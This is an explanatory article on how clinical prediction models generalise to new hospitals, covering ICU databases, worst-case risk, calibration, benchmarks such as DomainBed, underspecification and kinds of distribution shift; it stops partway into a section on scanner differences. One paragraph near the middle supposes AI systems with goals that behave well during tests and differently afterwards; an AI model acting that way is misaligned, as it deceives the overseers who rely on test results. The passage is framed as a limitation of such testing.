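# Generalising across hospitals: multi-centre clinical data as a test of distribution shift

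## What does it mean for a model to generalise to a new hospital?

Researchers use hospitals' electronic patient records to train machine-learning models, programs that learn from past cases to estimate something about a new one, such as the chance that a patient will die or develop sepsis (organ failure caused by infection). A model generalises if it does about as well on new patients as on the patients in its training data. Usually the new patients come from the same hospital. Generalising to a different hospital is harder because the patients, equipment and staff practices may all differ. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) note in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* that models that warn of a patient's decline usually work well in the hospitals that supplied their training data but less reliably elsewhere. The general name for this problem is distribution shift,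 a difference between the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in training and in use.

### What the records contain

An electronic health record is the file that staff use and update while caring for a patient. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) lists what one American hospital's system holds: transfers between wards, laboratory results, bacterial cultures, doctors' orders, prescriptions, doses given, billing codes for diagnoses and procedures, and free text such as discharge summaries. Staff in an intensive care unit (ICU), which treats and constantly monitors the most severely ill patients, also record infusions, urine and other fluid losses, and procedures in progress. They enter heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and temperature in a flowsheet, usually with one column per hour.

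Hospital staff record clinical data to treat patients and bill for the treatment, not for research. Measurements therefore come at irregular times, and a missing value may mean only that nobody ordered the test.

Much of the research on new hospitals uses four public databases of ICU records:

- MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) comes from one Boston hospital, and the current version, which Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024), in *MIMIC-IV*, document, has 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 patients between 2008 and 2022.
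- eICU has 200,859 stays at 208 hospitals across the United States in 2014 and 2015, which Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, drew from a remote-monitoring service run by Philips.
- HiRID covers more than 33,000 admissions to Bern University Hospital in Switzerland, according to Faltys, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *HiRID, a high time-resolution ICU dataset*, with readings as often as every two minutes.
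- AmsterdamUMCdb began with 23,106 admissions to a Dutch academic centre between 2003 and 2016, and the enlarged version that Elbers (2026), in *How to reuse data*, presented has about 78,000, up to 2023.

Of these, only eICU combines data from many separate hospitals. Elbers also lists newer collections that each cover several hospitals, including one from ten hospitals in Korea and one from twelve in the Netherlands.

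### From record to score

A common test is to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a patient's data. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) ran this test on eICU in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, and their procedure is typical enough to describe in full.

The study included only the first ICU stay of patients aged 18 to 89 and excluded anyone who died within the 48-hour window, because their outcome was already known. This left 30,680 patients, of whom 11.48% died in hospital.

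The researchers then turned each record into a table with one row per hour and 14 columns for quantities that change, such as vital signs and laboratory values. They added five facts that stay fixed, including admission weight. When an hour had no measurement, they carried the previous value forward. They rescaled the continuous variables to a mean of zero and a variance of one so that variables with large values would not dominate those with small ones. A recurrent neural network processed the rows in order, updating a running summary at each step. Its final layer turned the last summary into a score for the patient's risk of death.

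Call the table x, the outcome y (1 for death, 0 for survival) and the model f, so that the score, as a probability, is f(x). Training adjusts the model to make a loss small. The usual loss for a yes-or-no outcome is cross-entropy, which Rockenschaub and colleagues used:

$$\ell(f(x), y) = -y \log f(x) - (1-y)\log(1 - f(x))$$

A score of 0.9 costs about 0.1 if the patient dies and about 2.3 if the patient lives. Confident mistakes are expensive.

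Small changes to this recipe produce a different task. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) also predicts death in hospital, but uses only data from the first day. Rockenschaub and colleagues predicted death in the ICU from 24 hours of data and excluded everyone who died or went home within 30 hours. Accuracy figures from the three studies are not directly comparable, even where the studies use the same database.

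### Average risk and worst-case risk

Experiments need a unit that counts as one source of data, which the literature calls an environment or domain. It need not be a hospital. Zhang and colleagues used regions of the United States, and Rockenschaub and colleagues used whole databases. Whatever the unit, each environment e has its own distribution $P_e(x, y)$ of records and outcomes. The risk of a model in that environment is its expected loss there:

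$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

"Risk" in this sense is a property of the model, and has nothing to do with a patient's risk of dying.

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools all the training data and looks for the model with the lowest average loss. With $n_e$ patients from environment e and n patients in all, ERM minimises

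$$\sum_{e} \frac{n_e}{n}\,\hat{R}_e(f)$$

where the hat marks an estimate from the training sample. Large environments dominate this sum. In the eICU experiment the Midwest supplied 10,985 of the 18,007 patients in the three training regions, so about 61% of the weight fell on one region. Some works, including *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023), write ERM as a plain average over environments instead, and the two versions agree only when the environments are equal in size.

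Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) assumes, as Rockenschaub and colleagues explain, that the patients a model is trained on and the patients it is used on come from the same population. If they do, a model with low loss on a large enough training sample will also have low loss in use. At a new hospital, that assumption is in doubt.

Domain generalisation means training on several environments in order to do well in an unseen one. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) traces the problem to papers by Blanchard and colleagues in 2011 and Muandet and colleagues in 2013. Zhang and colleagues state the goal as a low worst-case risk:

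$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R_e(f)$$

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different distribution than the training data. $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ is the set of all environments the model might encounter.

The model with the lowest average risk across hospitals can differ from the one with the lowest maximum risk. Suppose one model has risks of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.50 at three equally large hospitals, and another has 0.33, 0.34 and 0.35. The first has the lower average (0.30 against 0.34), but the second has the lower maximum (0.35 against 0.50) and is better for patients at the third hospital.

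Nobody can compute the maximum risk, because the set includes hospitals whose data no researcher has. In practice, people measure the risk in one or a few held-out environments. That risk can't exceed the maximum, so a good result at one unseen hospital doesn't show how badly the model might do at another. The maximum is also a demanding target, because a single hospital with chaotic records can determine it. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), a survey of the field, describes an alternative, the average risk over all possible target environments. This is less demanding, but it requires some idea of which hospitals the model is likely to encounter.

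### New patients, new hospitals and local data

"Does it generalise?" can refer to three situations, and people do not always say which one they mean.

Using a model on new patients at a hospital that supplied its training data is in-distribution use, at least until the hospital changes its equipment or admissions policy. Even within one hospital, new patients may not closely match the training data. In its MIMIC-IV experiments, *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* treats the shift between care units as a problem in its own right.

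Domain generalisation deals with models used at a hospital that supplied no data, so the developers cannot adjust the model to that hospital first. If the hospital can provide some data, the developers can adjust the model before use, which is called domain adaptation. These data may or may not include outcomes. Records without outcomes show the new patients' characteristics but not how the patients fared.

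*PULSE-ICU* (2025) tests one model in both new-hospital situations. The paper reports training the model on MIMIC-IV and applying it unchanged to outside datasets, then continuing its training on 1%, 5%, 10%, 30%, 50% and 100% of each outside dataset's training data. Only the results from the unchanged model measure domain generalisation. A hospital with a few thousand past records of its own might reasonably care more about the 5% result.

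### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

A risk score should rank patients correctly by risk and give probabilities that match how often the outcome occurs, but a model can do either without the other.

The standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who died higher than a randomly chosen patient who survived; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the model raises an alarm for every patient who scores above a cut-off, precision is the share of alarms that concern patients who die, and recall is the share of deaths that had an alarm. The AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all levels of recall.

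Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about one in ten should die. In an invented example, a model sorts patients into three groups of 100 by predicted risk, and its predictions are exactly right at hospital A, where it was trained. At hospital B, patients in every group die half as often, so the model still ranks the groups correctly but its predicted risks are twice the observed death rates.

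| Group | Predicted risk | Deaths at A | Deaths at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| Middle | 20% | 20 | 10 |
| High | 80% | 80 | 40 |

At hospital B the model still ranks the groups perfectly by their true risk, but it predicts twice that risk, or 102 deaths where 51 occur. Even with the correct ranking, the AUROC at B is 0.81 rather than 1, because some patients in the middle group die while some in the high group live. Halving every prediction would make the model perfectly calibrated at B without changing the AUROC or AUPRC, because both depend only on the order of the scores.

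Two numbers describe the error, and *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) explains how to interpret them. The calibration intercept should be 0, and a negative value means that predictions are too high overall. The calibration slope, found by regressing actual outcomes on the predicted log-odds, should be 1. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones, while a slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough. For the model at hospital B, the intercept is about −1.6 and the slope is about 0.7.

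Calibration errors change who receives treatment. Van Calster and colleagues describe two British models for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, tested on two million patients. Their AUROCs were almost the same, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. A treatment threshold of 20% predicted risk would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 under QRISK2-2011 and 206 under NICE Framingham.

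The invented hospitals also show why the AUPRC is awkward for comparing sites. It halves from 0.73 at A to 0.37 at B because deaths are half as common at B. A single model's AUROC and AUPRC can also differ widely on the same data. *OC-Distill* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.731 and an AUPRC of 0.267 for one of its comparison models on the 48-hour death task, using eICU vital signs. That AUPRC is better than it looks, since a model that guesses has an AUPRC roughly equal to the death rate.

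In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) recommend reporting the AUROC together with a calibration plot and a measure of whether decisions improve. Some researchers prefer the AUPRC for rare outcomes, arguing that the AUROC makes a model that raises many false alarms look better than it is. Van Calster and colleagues reject that argument because the AUROC measures how well scores separate two groups and was never meant to account for the consequences of mistakes. Their case seems the stronger one for comparisons between hospitals, though many studies of new hospitals report only the AUROC.

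### External validation and the oracle

Internal validation tests a model on held-back patients from the population that supplied its training data. External validation uses patients from another place, period or setting. Internal validation can hardly detect the error at hospital B, because the training and held-back patients come from the same population, and the model's average prediction will match that population's death rate.

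It is hard to guess beforehand whether a model's predictions will be too high or too low at a new hospital. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked coronary arteries that researchers developed at 18 European and American centres, where 31% of patients had the disease. Its predictions were too high in Innsbruck (calibration intercept −1.04, slope 0.63), even though the higher prevalence there, 44%, might suggest they would be too low.

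An external AUROC should also be compared with the best AUROC achievable at that hospital. In the invented example, the AUROC is 0.89 at hospital A and 0.81 at hospital B because the patients who survive and those who die are harder to tell apart at B. The model already ranks patients at B as well as these three groups allow, so the lower AUROC does not show a failure to generalise.

To tell whether a model scores poorly because it is weak or because the patients' outcomes are hard to predict, researchers train a comparison model, called an oracle, with access to the test hospital's data. Zhang and colleagues used two kinds, one trained on the test environment alone and one on all environments together. The oracle gap is the oracle's score at the test hospital minus the score of the model that never saw that hospital. An oracle for hospital B would learn risks of 1%, 10% and 40%, and its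 AUROC would also be 0.81, so the AUROC gap is zero and only the calibration needs correcting.

Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend reporting an oracle whenever the outside dataset is large enough. An oracle trained on only a few hundred patients may be a poor model and can score below the one it is meant to benchmark. Part of an oracle's score may also come from shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the outcome at that hospital but may not hold elsewhere.

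## Why use hospitals to test how AI copes with changed data?

Most research on distribution shift has used images, which are free to download and easy to alter. Avati, Seneviratne and colleagues note in *BEDS-Bench*, a benchmark built from two public databases of patient records, that health records have had much less attention. Health records are also harder to get and to clean. Researchers who use them argue that the differences between hospitals arose naturally, that they know where each record came from, and that real models are moved from one hospital to another.

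### Colored MNIST and planted shortcuts

Colored MNIST is the standard artificial test. It divides images of handwritten digits into two classes and gives each digit one of two colours. The colour agrees with the class for 90% of images in one environment, 80% in another and only 10% in a third, so a model that learns colour and ignores shape has those same accuracies. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that the training methods it compared did well in the first two environments and badly in the third.

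The experimenter knows which feature a model should use here, because shape predicts the class everywhere and colour does not. But it is hard to think of a clinical measurement whose meaning reverses so completely between two hospitals. A method that copes with such a reversal may not help with milder, less regular changes.

Hospitals' data differ naturally, so researchers don't have to create the differences. But nobody has a list of the shortcuts in the data, so researchers can't tell from a low score at a new hospital which pattern misled the model. Zhang and colleagues tried to combine real hospital differences with a known shortcut by adding a column to the eICU records that copied the outcome but was wrong for a chosen share of patients. In the strongest version, the column was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions and for 90% in the test region. Special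 training methods did better than standard training (ERM) only when the added correlation was strong, and then only slightly.

### DomainBed and the demand for realistic tests

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, each with its own choice of datasets, networks and tuning, so a method could look better because its inventors had tuned it more. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) used their testbed, DomainBed, to compare nine training methods, including ERM, on seven image datasets under equal conditions. For each method and held-out environment, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the best. They repeated the study three times and trained 45,900 neural networks.

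The result depended on whose data was used to choose the best settings. The table gives average percentage accuracy in the unseen environments. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every training environment. CORAL and MMD push the features from different environments towards a common distribution.

| Data used to choose settings | Colored MNIST: ERM | Colored MNIST: IRM | All seven datasets: ERM | All seven datasets: best other method |
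|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back data from the training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| Data from the test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) |

On Colored MNIST, IRM beats ERM by almost 12 points when researchers tune settings on data from the test environment, but the advantage disappears when they tune on held-back training data. Developers who have no data from a new hospital can't tune on it, so the first two rows apply to them. Averaged across all seven datasets, no method beat ERM by more than one point, whichever data the researchers used for tuning.

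Their ERM also beat the best published results on several of the datasets. They attribute this mainly to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits DomainBed with showing that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

Newer methods have moved ahead a little. PACS is a DomainBed dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. For this dataset, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists 83.8% for ERM, 81.1% for IRM and 87.3% for the best method, which divides the work among several sub-networks. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already reached 85.7% with ERM in 2020, and using that figure reduces the best method's lead over ERM from 3.5 points to 1.6.

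The special methods may not work, or the datasets may not contain the problem that the methods are meant to solve. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz took the second possibility seriously. They asked why a network that has seen only photographs should recognise cartoons, when anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect and label a few. They suggested medical imaging in different hospitals and self-driving cars in different cities as more realistic tests.

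Standard image benchmarks have become less useful for testing distribution shift. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that their environments are similar to one another. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, scores highly on these benchmarks with no further training, possibly because its training data included the test images. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) proposes changing how researchers pretrain the networks and using several test environments instead of one.

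### What holding out a hospital imitates

A company that sells a warning system trains it on some hospitals' records and installs it in others. Researchers can reproduce this by testing a model on a hospital left out of its training data. They can also vary how much the test data differ from the training data by holding out a ward, a hospital, a region or a country. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026) combines nine ICU databases from three continents, covering 400,000 patients. Many of the records include the ward, the type of admission and the approximate year. Even one hospital can supply two environments, as the Boston hospital behind the MIMIC database did when it changed its ICU software in 2008.

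Testing on data that differ more is not always more realistic. Londschien and colleagues kept three databases mainly for testing because they expected these to differ most from the others. One comes from a Chinese children's hospital, and a developer would be unlikely to expect software made for adult ICUs to work there.

Testing on a held-out hospital can also miss a shortcut. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer model that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. In practice, the model would be used on lesions that nobody had marked yet. If doctors at the held-out hospital draw the same marks, the model will pass the test and still fail in the clinic.

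A more basic weakness is the small number of independent sources. Suppose a model's true score varies between hospitals with standard deviation $\sigma_h$, and that researchers test it on n patients at each of k hospitals. The standard error of its average score is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_h^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{kn}}$$

where $\sigma_p$ describes the variation between patients. More patients shrink only the second term. If scores vary between hospitals by 4 AUROC points, an average over five hospitals has a standard error of at least 1.8 points, however many patients each one supplies. Comparing two methods at the same hospitals is easier, because what matters then is how much the difference between them varies.

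According to *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021), a widely used tumour dataset has 450,000 image patches, but they come from only 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Models are usually tested on the hospital whose patches look most distinctive, so the results cover only one hospital, chosen for being unusual. The eICU dataset includes far more hospitals, but they may be too alike to make a hard test.

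Researchers also usually have to complete training and sign an agreement before they can download ICU records, and some records are altered before researchers receive them. D'Amour and colleagues used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. To protect privacy, the data excluded free text and rare diagnoses, and many variable names were disguised, values slightly changed and dates shifted. They consider the data suitable only for studying methods. Restricted access does make the test patients' records less likely to be in the training data of a model trained on the open web.

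Mistakes on hospital data would also matter in practice. Avati and colleagues warn that models can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar patients, and all the algorithms they tested generalised poorly. This risk is a good reason to study hospitals, but it does not make hospital data more useful for distinguishing good methods from bad ones.

### Stable physiology and varying treatment

Domain generalisation can work only if something stays the same between environments. In medicine, that could plausibly be how the body works. Londschien and colleagues give the example of vasopressors, drugs that should raise blood pressure in any hospital. Patients who receive them also die more often, because doctors give them to the sickest, but the strength of that association depends on how readily a hospital prescribes them. A model that relied on the drugs' effect on blood pressure and discounted their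 association with death should perform better in new hospitals.

Hospital routine and patients' physiology are hard to separate in the records. Staff usually measure creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, in the morning, and take extra samples at other hours from patients who worry them. The hour of a test therefore carries information about hospital routine. But kidney function also varies over the day, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge, so the hour carries some physiological information too.

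The outcomes have the same problem, because researchers often derive them from routine care. Londschien and colleagues define circulatory failure as blood lactate above 2 mmol/l together with either mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg or treatment to raise the pressure. Given identical patients, a hospital that starts that treatment earlier will therefore record more circulatory failure, and one that seldom measures lactate will record less. Even a model that represented physiology perfectly would lose accuracy at both hospitals, and the loss would look like a failure to generalise.

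Death is a more clear-cut outcome, but the number of deaths in a hospital depends on how many dying patients it sends home or to a hospice. Londschien and colleagues add that the rules for labelling other clinical events differ between studies.

### Models with equal scores can rely on different things

A model can fail at a new hospital because the best model for the training data uses a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues describe another cause, underspecification. Training is underspecified if many different models have about the lowest risk on the training distribution that training can achieve. These models score about the same on held-back patients, so an arbitrary choice, such as the random numbers that set the network's starting weights, determines which one the developers get.

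The researchers looked for this by training the same model several times, changing only such details each time, and comparing the results on altered or unfamiliar data.

- **Eye disease.** Ten models looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They differed only in the random start of their final training. Their AUROCs varied more on 287 photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on 3,712 ordinary test photographs (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on every familiar camera and clearly different calibration on the new one.
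- **Skin conditions.** Ten models had similar overall accuracy but varied more within some skin types. For one type, with 798 test images, chance was an unlikely explanation (p = 0.03). For another, with 437, it was a sufficient one (p = 0.29).
- **Genetic risk.** A thousand linear models predicted pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants are so closely correlated that one can stand in for another, and each model used a different selection. All did about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank. Their ranking there said little about their ranking on non-British participants (rank correlation 0.135).

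The fourth medical experiment used the veterans' records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The researchers trained 15 recurrent networks, using three designs with five random starts each. On ordinary test patients, the models scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a version of the AUPRC adjusted for how common the injury was. The researchers then shifted every patient's record by a fixed number of hours and removed blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing the injury. Scores fell and varied more between models. Two models that differed only in their random start each changed many of their alarms, but mostly for different patients or at different times. A model trained without time stamps scored just as well on ordinary patients, so knowing the time was not necessary for that performance.

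These experiments are limited because there were few photographs from the new camera, and the kidney study altered familiar records instead of using records from a new hospital. But they do show that models with equal scores can perform differently when the data changes. So if researchers benchmark each method by training it once and testing it at one hospital, the winning method may have come first because of a lucky random starting point in training.

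### Does accuracy at home predict accuracy elsewhere?

Underspecification would matter less if the model that did best on data like its training data also did best on different data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted in-distribution against out-of-distribution accuracy for more than 3,000 models. They rescaled the axes so that differences near 0% and 100% counted for more, and the points for many image datasets then fell almost on a straight line. For satellite images from later years, the line explained 98% of the variation. The models were less accurate on the new data, but their ranking stayed largely the same.

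The tumour slides did not fit the pattern. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from the training hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, which is guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove this spread, so random starts alone cannot explain it. Stronger variation in the training images reduced the spread.

Later work complicates this result. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) reports that all its pretrained models passed 90% on the same task, and that larger ones tended to do better. That suggests a much narrower spread among good modern models, which is hard to reconcile with Miller and colleagues' finding that pretraining on everyday photographs did not tighten the relation. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*,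 Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found an inverse relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance in several datasets. In those cases, choosing models by their in-distribution score will miss the best ones for new environments.

A strong positive correlation between models' accuracy where they were trained and their accuracy elsewhere may be a sign of a poor test. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a test reveals reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut changes enough between environments to hurt the models that use it. Models that gained accuracy where they were trained by using the shortcut would then lose accuracy elsewhere, and the correlation would disappear. Most popular benchmarks show the correlation, so on this argument they cannot measure the benefit of removing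 shortcuts, and ERM's good results on them are unsurprising. The argument also applies to hospitals, since natural shifts between them may not expose a shortcut. The absence of the correlation does not prove that a test is good, because noisy labels can also scatter the scores.

An average can also hide failures at a new hospital. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell normal from abnormal chest X-rays in four collections and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across the models, accuracy on the original collections and accuracy on the new one had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched for the images on which this relation was most strongly reversed, and found 55,000 (77%) with a correlation of −0.60. Models that were more accurate on the original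 collections tended to be less accurate on these images, but the overall correlation hid this because they did much better on the rest.

A search for bad cases will tend to find some, so the researchers checked their result by choosing the images with one group of models and measuring the correlation using another. Random selections of images kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost none, which suggests that the search had not merely found hard cases. In the tumour slides, they found negative correlations on subsets of about 25% and 40% of the images from two hospitals. But the search requires the correct answers for the new hospital's images, so a hospital cannot use it to screen a model before collecting those answers.

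Algorithms that estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled data could avoid that requirement. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current algorithms fail on datasets whose subgroups contain strong misleading correlations, the kind of data on which a hospital would most need them.

### Do the lessons apply outside medicine?

The method that works best on ICU records may not work best on satellite images or text. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark did poorly on another. They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to one's own problem. *OoD-Bench* (2022) sorted datasets by two kinds of shift and found that algorithms that did well on one kind had limitations on the other. Rankings from hospital data are therefore most useful for problems with similar shifts,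 such as those in other records that people create at work under local rules.

Underspecification also occurs outside medicine. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. But they differed widely in how strongly they associated occupations with gender, and the correlation between these associations and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

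Hospitals are useful for AI safety research because a model that has passed its tests can be moved to a setting its developers did not design, where someone eventually records the outcomes. Researchers can then measure how well the test results predicted the model's performance there. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* quotes Salaudeen as warning against assuming that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees good performance in use.

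The hospital experiments leave out much of what concerns safety researchers about more capable systems. The models score fixed records and take no actions, so their mistakes do not change the data they see next. Nobody is trying to deceive them. They have no goals that could lead them to behave well during a test and differently afterwards, and testing on a held-out hospital would be a poor way to catch a system that had such goals.

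## What differs between hospitals, and how do models come to depend on it?

An oracle can show that a model does worse than it should at a new hospital, but not why. Hospitals admit different patients, use different equipment, order tests at different times and keep records in different ways. Some of these differences leave a good model's predictions correct, but others make them wrong in a way that nobody can detect without knowing the patients' outcomes.

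### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution of records x and outcomes y splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

Write S for the training hospitals and T for the new one. Researchers name a shift after the factor that changes.

- Covariate shift: $P_S(x) \neq P_T(x)$, while $P_S(y \mid x) = P_T(y \mid x)$. The new hospital may have older patients, but two patients with identical records run the same risk at either place.
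- Label shift: $P_S(y) \neq P_T(y)$, while $P_S(x \mid y) = P_T(x \mid y)$. More patients die at the new hospital, but those who die have the same kinds of records as those who died in the training hospitals, and so do those who survive.
- Concept shift: $P_S(y \mid x) \neq P_T(y \mid x)$. The same record goes with a different risk.

In the invented example, patients in every risk group died half as often at hospital B as at hospital A. This is pure concept shift, because each risk group was the same size at both hospitals. Label shift also changes P(y | x), by Bayes' theorem, but the change is regular enough that a single number can correct it.

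The kind of shift also depends on what the record contains. PICdb, one of the databases Londschien and colleagues used, comes from a Chinese children's hospital. *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (Burger, Sergeev and colleagues, 2024) reports that its patients are on average under one year old, compared with over 60 in other ICU databases. The typical creatinine level in PICdb is between a half and two-thirds of the level in the other databases. Infants have less muscle and make less creatinine, so a value that is normal for an adult can mean kidney failure in a baby. If the record leaves out age, the same creatinine value goes with two different risks, which is concept shift. Including age turns the difference into covariate shift, but a model that has seen only adults still has had no chance to learn what the value means in a baby.

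### Case mix and base rates

Rockenschaub and colleagues used ICU stays from four databases to predict death. The share of these stays that ended in death was 5.5% in eICU, 7.3% in MIMIC-IV, 8.2% in HiRID and 15.8% in AmsterdamUMCdb.

The researchers' exclusion rules account for part of this range. The rules, one of which dropped patients who died or left within 30 hours, removed 49% of the Amsterdam stays but only 38% of the eICU stays. Amsterdam's unit takes mostly surgical patients, and half of its stays last a day or less. Dividing the same deaths by all stays before exclusions gives 8.0% in Amsterdam and 3.4% in eICU, which lowers the ratio between the two from 2.9 to 2.4.

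Acute kidney injury was least common in Amsterdam (18.6% of stays) and most common in MIMIC-IV (41.7%), so Amsterdam's patients were not sicker by every measure.

The share of a test's warnings that are correct depends on the death rate, even if the test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a test for impending death has a sensitivity (recall) of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, so it clears 90% of the patients who will live. Of 1,000 patients at the eICU rate, 55 die. The test flags 44 of them, along with about 95 survivors, so its positive predictive value (precision) is 44/139, or about 0.32. At the Amsterdam rate, 158 die, and the test flags 126 of them and 84 survivors, which raises the value to 0.60.

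Under label shift, developers can correct for this. Bayes' theorem gives the odds of death for a patient with record x as

$$\frac{P(y=1 \mid x)}{P(y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid y=1)}{P(x \mid y=0)} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where π is the hospital's death rate. The first factor on the right is the same at both hospitals if P(x | y) is the same. Dividing one hospital's equation by the other's therefore removes it and leaves a rule for turning an old prediction $p_S$ into a new one $p_T$:

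$$\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \frac{p_S}{1-p_S} \times \frac{\pi_T/(1-\pi_T)}{\pi_S/(1-\pi_S)}$$

Raising the death rate from 5.5% to 15.8% multiplies every patient's odds of death by 3.2. For a patient with a positive test, the odds rise from 0.47 to 1.5, which is a probability of 0.60, as before. Because the multiplier is the same for everyone, the correction changes only the calibration intercept, not the ranking of patients or the AUROC. It requires only the new hospital's death rate, which the hospital usually knows.

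The correction can be badly wrong when its assumption fails. At the invented hospital B, the overall death rate was 17%, against 34% at A. The formula changes A's predictions of 2%, 20% and 80% to 0.8%, 9% and 61%, but the true risks at B are 1%, 10% and 40%. The corrected model predicts 71 deaths where 51 occur. This is closer than the original model's 102, but the corrected model still greatly overestimates the risk for the highest-risk patients.

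This correction can also do harm where none is needed. Suppose more patients die in Amsterdam only because more of them arrive severely ill, and their records show how ill they are. This is covariate shift, and a good model already predicts high risks for those patients. Multiplying their odds by 3.2 would count their illness twice. A hospital can guard against this by first comparing the model's average prediction with its own death rate, which would already match in this example. In practice, the two often differ. Rockenschaub and colleagues found that models trained on three databases frequently overestimated risk in the fourth, and that models often needed recalibrating even when they still ranked patients well.

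### Monitors, laboratories and scanners

Hospitals can record different numbers for the same patient because their equipment differs. Bedside monitors store readings at different intervals. Laboratories measure the same substance with different assays (chemical methods), which can give different values for one blood sample. The software also determines which items staff can enter and under what names.

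Harmonisation, the conversion of records to common variables and units, removes only some of the differences between hospitals. Burger and colleagues harmonised nine databases with more than 600,000 stays and plotted the records using t-SNE, which places similar records close together. The records still clustered by source hospital. Patients and treatments also differ between hospitals, so the plot can't show how much of the clustering comes from equipment, and t-SNE tends to exaggerate the gaps between groups.

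A neural network can learn to recognise where a chest X-ray came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network to identify the source of each image. On images it had not seen, it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana.

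The network identified the hospital partly from a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, because tokens differ between hospitals. But it could also identify the hospital without the token. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect this is due to slight differences in how hospitals take, process and compress the images.

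A pneumonia model has good reason to use this information. If h stands for the training hospitals, the best prediction anyone can make from an image x is

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid x)\,P(y=1 \mid x, h)$$

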